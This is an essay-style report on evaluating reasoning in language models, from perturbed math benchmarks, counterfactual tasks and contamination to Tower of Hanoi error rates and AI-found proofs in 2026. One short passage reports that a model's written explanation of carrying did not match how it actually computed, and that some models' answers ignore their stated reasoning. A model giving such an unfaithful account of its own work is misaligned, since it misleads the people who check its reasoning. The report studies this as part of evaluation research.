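Subtracting the kiwis is understandable, because people rarely mention small fruit in an arithmetic problem for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the altered questions, so Opus wrote new statements meant to be irrelevant for 945 questions. The models' scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the statements to be truly irrelevant.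 On those questions, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The gap also closed for GPT-4o, a model from the original study, so the main cause was the choice of questions rather than progress in the models. This is good evidence that much of the 2024 result came from ambiguity.

But the filter may have removed too much. One rejected statement was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore when asked about today's price. In 2024, o1-preview failed to ignore a similar statement. The question gave current prices and asked what Liam should pay now, but mentioned that prices had been 10 percent lower last year, and the model subtracted 10 percent. A language model that judges ambiguity may therefore reject the statements that mislead language models. With Opus as a second judge, 36 percent of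 the statements were kept instead of 12 percent, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the finding more convincing, though both judges were language models. The stricter test also had only 117 questions, so it could miss a real drop of a few points.

### Changed rules

Changing the numbers in a question doesn't change the method for solving it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules the method depends on. In base nine, for example, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. The paper's 11 tasks also included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and finding chords on a retuned guitar.

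A model could fail such a task because it ignored the changed rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it did consistently worse under the changed rules than under the normal ones. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 showed the same pattern, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance. Models that did better under the normal rules usually also did better under the changed rules, so they had some skill that carried over.

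The addition results suggest that familiarity with the base mattered. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on two-digit sums but did not close it in bases 9, 11 and 16.

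This doesn't show that the models lacked the carrying rule, because each base also needs its own table of single-digit sums. In base nine, for example, 5 + 6 is 12. Someone who learned arithmetic in base ten knows the rule but must work out the new sums, and will be slower and make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse under time pressure but could get the answers right with enough time.

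Some changed tasks are harder for reasons other than being unfamiliar. Musicians often find a note in an unfamiliar key by recalling the tune in its usual key and then shifting it, which adds a step. A changed rule may also be less new than it seems. Wu and colleagues asked for drawings of rotated objects, but the internet probably contains code that draws some of them.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed how general such failures were. Responding to critics who had tested models on analogies in a rearranged alphabet, they presented evidence that models could solve these too. The sizes of the gaps in 2023 are a poor guide to current models, which can discover the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

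### Knights and knaves

Researchers who choose the training data can measure memorization more directly. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", Bob must be a knave, because if he were a knight, Ann would be a knight telling a lie. Ann is therefore a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer reverses. Bob must be a knight, because a knave who said this would be telling the truth, and Ann must be a knave.

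Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people, and then altered the puzzles. Their memorization score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after alteration) / all puzzles.

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 40 of those after a change, its score is 0.5. The trained models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Scores were higher when the researchers changed what someone in the puzzle said than when they changed only the wording. When they swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost every puzzle wrong.

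The score can be high without any memorization. A solver that gets each puzzle right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, will solve the original and fail the altered copy 21 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3). A fairer measure is the difference between the score on training puzzles and on puzzles the model has never seen. Xie and colleagues generally found higher scores on training puzzles, which is good evidence of memorization. The results with swapped roles are less convincing evidence, because the new roles conflict with what the words normally mean and might confuse people too.

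The same models also got better at new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers shown, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 ways, so guessing would succeed about 0.4 percent of the time. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes as well.

As training continued, Llama3-8B memorized more puzzles, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. A probe of its internal activity also separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, but did much worse on the model before this training. The model therefore learned a general method while memorizing examples, as the networks that grokked modular addition did for a time.

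### Training on the variants

Changing the numbers in a question stops working as a test once developers train models on such variations. A program can fill the toy template in thousands of ways, and a model trained on the results may learn to subtract the last three numbers from the total, which gives the right answer for every version. A model could store one such formula for each of GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates and do very well on the benchmark without being able to solve a new kind of problem. Each formula is a small algorithm, but together they work like a lookup table indexed by type of question rather than by individual question.

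Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions made from 50 templates, each with one extra condition added to the original problem. The model improved slightly on other templates with one extra condition but got worse on questions with two. They concluded that more training data would probably not improve reasoning. One small model is weak evidence for that, and o1-preview already answered 94 percent of the questions with two extra conditions correctly. Xie and colleagues, however, found that training on puzzles of one size improved performance on other sizes. Whether training on variants teaches a template or a general method seems to depend on the model and on how varied the problems are.

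### Looking for contamination

Developers often remove training passages that share long strings of words with test questions, and some also compare passages by meaning to catch copies that are worded differently. People without access to the training data have to look in the model's behavior for signs that it was trained on test questions.

One sign of contamination, also seen in the Qwen models, is that a model assigns unusually high probability to the test questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, but the correlation was modest (0.36).

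The exceptions show how unreliable this sign is. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest values but similar gaps. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B gave the questions fairly low probability but had one of the largest gaps. Its developers trained it with a system that rewards correct steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this system passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they gave the questions high probability and their published training data contained a few of the questions.

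A test can also affect a model that has never trained on its questions. Developers may collect training data that resembles a well-known test, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either would raise the score on the public test without leaving copied text in the training data.

Testing a commercial model also risks exposing the questions, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but they held a few back in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, and a published set can enter the training data of any later model.

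Whether a question is "unseen" is also a matter of degree. A model's training data may include the toy question word for word, the same question with other numbers, or thousands of other problems about finding a missing part of a total. *Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes contamination by the test questions from contamination by training examples for the same task. Someone with the full training data could search for both, but would still have to decide how similar a problem must be to count as seen. Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

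### Final answers and the steps behind them

Even with better questions, these tests would leave some doubt because they all judge a model by its answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* argues that answers alone can't settle whether a model reasons, since the same answer can come from recall, association or step-by-step work. It defines reasoning as a search in which the next step and the decision to stop depend on what earlier steps found. Some questions in so-called reasoning tests need no such search. For example, one asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which nobody could work out without having met the term.

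The guide also recommends checking that the model's written steps are valid and faithful. Steps are valid if each one is correct and they support the conclusion, and faithful if the model relied on them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its account of carrying was valid but not faithful.

Testers can often check validity automatically, for example by redoing the arithmetic. To check faithfulness, they can change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. In the toy question, a model might write 31 + 8 + 9 = 48. If testers change the 48 to 50, a model that relies on this step should answer 12. An answer of 14 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

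Critics of this approach cite experiments in which models gave the same answer after researchers cut or corrupted the models' written reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* accepts that written steps are often unfaithful, but favors measuring and improving their faithfulness over ignoring them.

The emphasis on written steps also has a drawback, because judging models only by their written reasoning would miss algorithms that run internally. The guide classes grokking as a form of association, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds by an exact procedure and writes no steps. The guide acknowledges that reasoning can be internal, but notes that outside researchers can't see the parameters or internal activity of many leading models.

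## Longer, harder and unsolved problems

Someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers by carrying can also add thirty-digit numbers, given enough time. Testers can therefore look for a general rule by setting problems much longer than any the model is likely to have seen. They don't need new wording or secret questions, because there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of thirty-digit numbers and almost none have appeared in print. A model that reliably gets such sums right must have a method, but one that gets them wrong may either lack the rule or know it and make a mistake while applying it.

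### Multiplication with more digits

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and earlier language models on multiplication and two other kinds of multi-step problem. They gave the models worked examples, trained them on questions and answers, and trained them on step-by-step solutions. They reported limits with every approach.

One reason they examined is that surface patterns can give parts of an answer. The last digit of 478 × 356 must be 8 because 8 × 6 is 48. Rounding gives a good estimate of the first digit. But the middle digits of the answer, 170,168, depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. A model that relies on such patterns can produce answers that look almost right at any length.

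Dziri and colleagues also derived how errors accumulate as a procedure gets longer. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products. A model that got each product right 99 percent of the time and did everything else perfectly would get 91 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but only 37 percent of ten-digit ones. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the same two explanations came up again two years later in a dispute about reasoning models.

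### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles of adjustable length to test models that write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has three stages:

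1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the smaller disks on top of it.

The first and third stages use the same method on a smaller stack, so each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Solving n disks therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The rule takes a few lines to write down, but the list of moves it produces grows exponentially with the number of disks.

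The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to fail at seven or eight disks. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even with plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size when they were told the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

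*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. One was that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not thirteen, and some outputs included a statement that the model was stopping to keep the answer short.

Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures.

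Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the larger River Crossing puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. The output limit explains less of the models' failure, because an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made a wrong move long before they reached the limit.

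The programs show that the models could state the rule, but they may have remembered it, since it appears in many textbooks. A model that can run its program would also get the answer right, which is enough for competence as this report defines it. Shojaee and colleagues, however, wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. Their experiment with the supplied algorithm is better evidence on that question, and it suggests that the models had more trouble following the rule than finding it.

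### How small errors add up

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the solution, its chance of solving a puzzle that takes m moves is pᵐ. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
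| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that follows the right algorithm but makes one mistake in 10,000 moves will therefore solve nine out of ten puzzles with ten disks and almost none with fifteen. Someone who saw only the scores might think it had memorized the solutions for up to ten or twelve disks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which a model's chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, about 690 at 99.9 percent and about 6,900 at 99.99 percent. An improvement too small to notice on short problems can therefore make a model capable of tasks ten times as long.

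One experiment tested execution by itself. Models received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as they were given one word after another. They didn't have to plan anything or recall anything from training. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet could execute 432.

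However, the errors were not independent. When Sinha and colleagues put false totals into the record of earlier steps, models without written reasoning made more mistakes on later steps, but the reasoning models they tested did not.

Some of Apple's results fit the simple formula. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3 percent per move. At that rate it would solve about 3 percent of nine-disk puzzles, so its apparent collapse to a score near zero in 25 or fewer attempts needs no special explanation.

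The formula fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. It solved five disks almost every time, which requires an accuracy of about 99.8 percent per move. At that rate it should have solved eight disks about 60 percent of the time, but it failed on most of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 moves with twelve, although the rule and the size of each step were the same. Random slips would not usually come earlier in a longer puzzle. Lawsen mentions that on large puzzles, models tend to go straight to the list of moves without working through the positions, so Claude may have used a less careful method on the longer tasks.

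An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) looks more like a half-remembered solution. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were right, but on move 23 it tried to move the fifth disk, when the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered turn. It went on making illegal moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, the number of moves needed for six disks. One example isn't enough to establish how the model worked, but random slips alone would not make it stop there.

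River Crossing gave the most suggestive evidence of memorization. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude typically made a mistake by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger versions. They acknowledge that River Crossing offers more choices at each step than the Tower of Hanoi, but argue that finding an 11-move solution still means searching far fewer possibilities than finding a 255-move one. That difference matters less if the solver knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi, because it then doesn't need to search. The two puzzles differ in both familiarity and the need for search, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

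Giving the model one position at a time and asking only for the next move is a better way to tell slips from a missing rule. *LEAD* (2026) uses this method alongside the usual one, in which the input includes all the model's earlier work. If accuracy on isolated positions is as high for fifteen disks as for five, the model has the rule, and its failures on whole puzzles come from the length of the task. If accuracy drops on unfamiliar positions, the rule is probably missing or incomplete.

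The limits have moved since 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), all the models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 handled the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level and none solved the fifth. These models are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which complete nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

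### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also be accurate on long sequences without learning the rule a scientist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the movements of planets, and the network predicted their paths very accurately.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a small amount of new information about the forces on the planets and examined how it extrapolated. Newton's law makes gravitational force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should use it to fill in the missing forces. The actual network's predictions did not follow the law, and the formula the researchers found to fit them made no physical sense.

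This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network had no general rule. The network might have used a method like Kepler's ellipses, which is short and predicts positions well but doesn't help with forces. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on such tests also did better when trained for related tasks. The missing law therefore has practical consequences, even if it doesn't affect the original predictions.

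### Points one unit apart

The testers knew the answers to all the problems discussed so far. Unsolved problems rule out recall more reliably, because no training text can contain the solution. In 2026, language models solved several famous ones.

One was the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement that gives slightly more and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture.

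Erdős's method also uses a grid, but counts pairs of points that are farther apart. In a large grid, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances equal to one. Each of these points then has 16 partners at distance one instead of 4, so there are about 8n pairs.

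The number 65 works because it is 5 × 13, and both primes factor further using i, the square root of −1, as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, while multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, a different point at the same distance from zero. Including another suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of partners to 32. But the primes get larger, so the distance grows and the grid must be bigger. The gain is therefore tiny compared with n. The number of pairs grows as n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant, and this exponent shrinks towards 1 as n increases.

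OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Each number of the form a + bi is specified by two ordinary fractions, a and b, so the system has degree 2. There are systems of any higher degree, in which a well-chosen prime splits into more factors. The simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses only the prime 101. As the degree rises, 101 splits into more factors, and each pair of factors gives another choice, as 2 + i and 2 − i did. The resulting numbers are points in a space of many dimensions, but keeping one coordinate of each puts them on a plane.

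Suppose, using made-up figures, that each step up in degree multiplies the number of points, n, by at most 1,000 and the number of partners per point by at least 2. After f steps there are at most 1,000ᶠ points, each with at least 2ᶠ partners. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has at least about n^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs grows roughly as n^1.1 or faster. The extra 0.1 in the exponent does not shrink as n grows, so this would disprove the conjecture. The actual gain is much smaller. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

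The hard part is finding number systems that preserve the gain. As the degree rises, the whole numbers of a system can become too thinly spread, and many combinations of factors may not correspond to any actual number. The model avoided both problems by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems in which these losses stay limited.

### What was new in the proof

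Number theorists already knew about these towers and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues also trace the method of counting combinations of factors to earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. *Beyond the Library* (2026) turned the proof into 14,831 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and took only two results from the earlier research the proof cites, both about the existence of the towers.

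The new step was to let the degree of the number system grow without limit in a problem about points on a plane. Sawin explains that people missed it because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid, which is to choose one other number system and take larger and larger primes, gives the same result as the original grid in every system. A mathematician who tried this would see no reason to think that the number system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using many systems of limited degree and found none.

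Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. That seems true of the mathematical tools it used, but most of the problem was choosing the right ones.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard that choice was. He takes the difficulty of a proof to be roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers adjusts the measure to

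2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs once the hint is available. Like Levin's measure of programs, this puts information and time on one scale.

For the unit distance proof, the first hint to the expert is to look for a counterexample. This hint is one bit if the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. The next hint is to generalize Erdős's grid, and the last is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the complete hint would be fairly short, and shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem. He calls this speculation because nobody has worked out the lengths.

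Gowers's account explains how experts can fail to solve a problem for 80 years even though it has a fairly short solution. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its reasoning trying to build counterexamples, drawing on many areas of mathematics, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

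Later results are harder to describe as new uses of known tools. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said that the proof uses a completely new code, unlike the ones researchers in the field had used (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

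### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps can be undone near every point, meaning that two nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture claimed that any such map over the complex numbers can be undone everywhere.

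What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, gives the map in full. It turns (x, y, z) into the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y is zero, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the first line is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4, and the other two lines are zero. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output, so the map can't be undone everywhere. A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, which means the map can be undone near each point.

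Checking the map takes minutes, but Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant (Tao's post says 1,299), and all of them have to cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the whole map has only 360 to adjust.

Mathematicians soon found a simpler explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Usually, any of the cubic's three linear factors could have been the original one, so three different inputs give the same output. If you also know roughly what the input was, you can tell which one was used. The counterexample restricts this multiplication to a carefully chosen set of inputs, and Tao says he has no fully satisfying explanation of why that set has the right shape.

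The blogger John Cook noticed a contrast between finding an answer and recalling it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports that Claude still replied a few days later that no counterexample existed. He does not say which version of Claude gave this reply. We would expect it if the counterexample was missing from the training data.

### A lower bound for every circuit

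On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there is one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, and the permanent adds all of these products while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products.

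The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. The conjecture says that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives Anthropic's result, which is that the number needed is at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)),

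for some constant c. This equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, that power is 3 when n is about 134 million and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It eventually passes every fixed number, so no polynomial can keep up, but it grows extremely slowly.

Both companies' proofs use a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field, according to Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Neither uses the geometric program that other researchers had developed for this problem. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to 张 (2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

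Extending the argument from efficiency beyond tables would require a lower bound showing that every collection of heuristics for conversation must be too large to build. VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound, but only for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow says that its proof does not provide a way to handle ordinary computation and that P versus NP remains far out of reach. The result therefore does not help prove the bound for conversation.

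AI has also produced evidence in the other direction. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. That experts have been wrong about such limits is a reason for caution when arguing that only an exponentially large program can do a task.

### Search with a checker

The models can't have recalled these solutions as finished answers. They also can't have copied an answer to a similar problem with small changes, at least for the unit distance proof, because the obvious ways to extend the old construction fail. But the solutions don't show how the models found their ideas, and a model could reach a correct proof by luck.

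A checker can make a model reliable at tasks where it rarely succeeds. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed once in 1,000 times. If a program such as Lean rejects the failures, 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding a correct proof. A checker also keeps occasional errors from ruining long tasks. A model that makes 99.99 percent of its moves correctly would rarely finish the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, but if something caught each wrong move, it would need only about three corrections. This may be how models can produce very long proofs. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines.

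Search alone cannot explain these results, because each additional bit of missing information doubles the number of possibilities. A system that finds a proof in thousands of attempts, when blind search would need more than are physically possible, must be choosing its attempts well. For the unit distance problem, the model produced the complete proof in one attempt, so it did not depend on an outside checker. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI #170* that Anthropic's Mythos model also solved the problem, sometimes with a different argument, so the success was probably not a fluke.

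Famous solutions are still poor evidence of reliability. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood points out that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. To measure competence, we would need to know how many problems a model attempted, how many it solved and how many false proofs it offered as confidently as its correct ones.

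Mathematical work that can't be checked automatically may also lag behind. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed another model's help to read it, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. Lean can verify the theorem but can't assess how well the paper explains it. Gowers notes that mathematicians also build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions. He expects AI to become good at these too, but judging whether a definition is useful can take years of other people's work.
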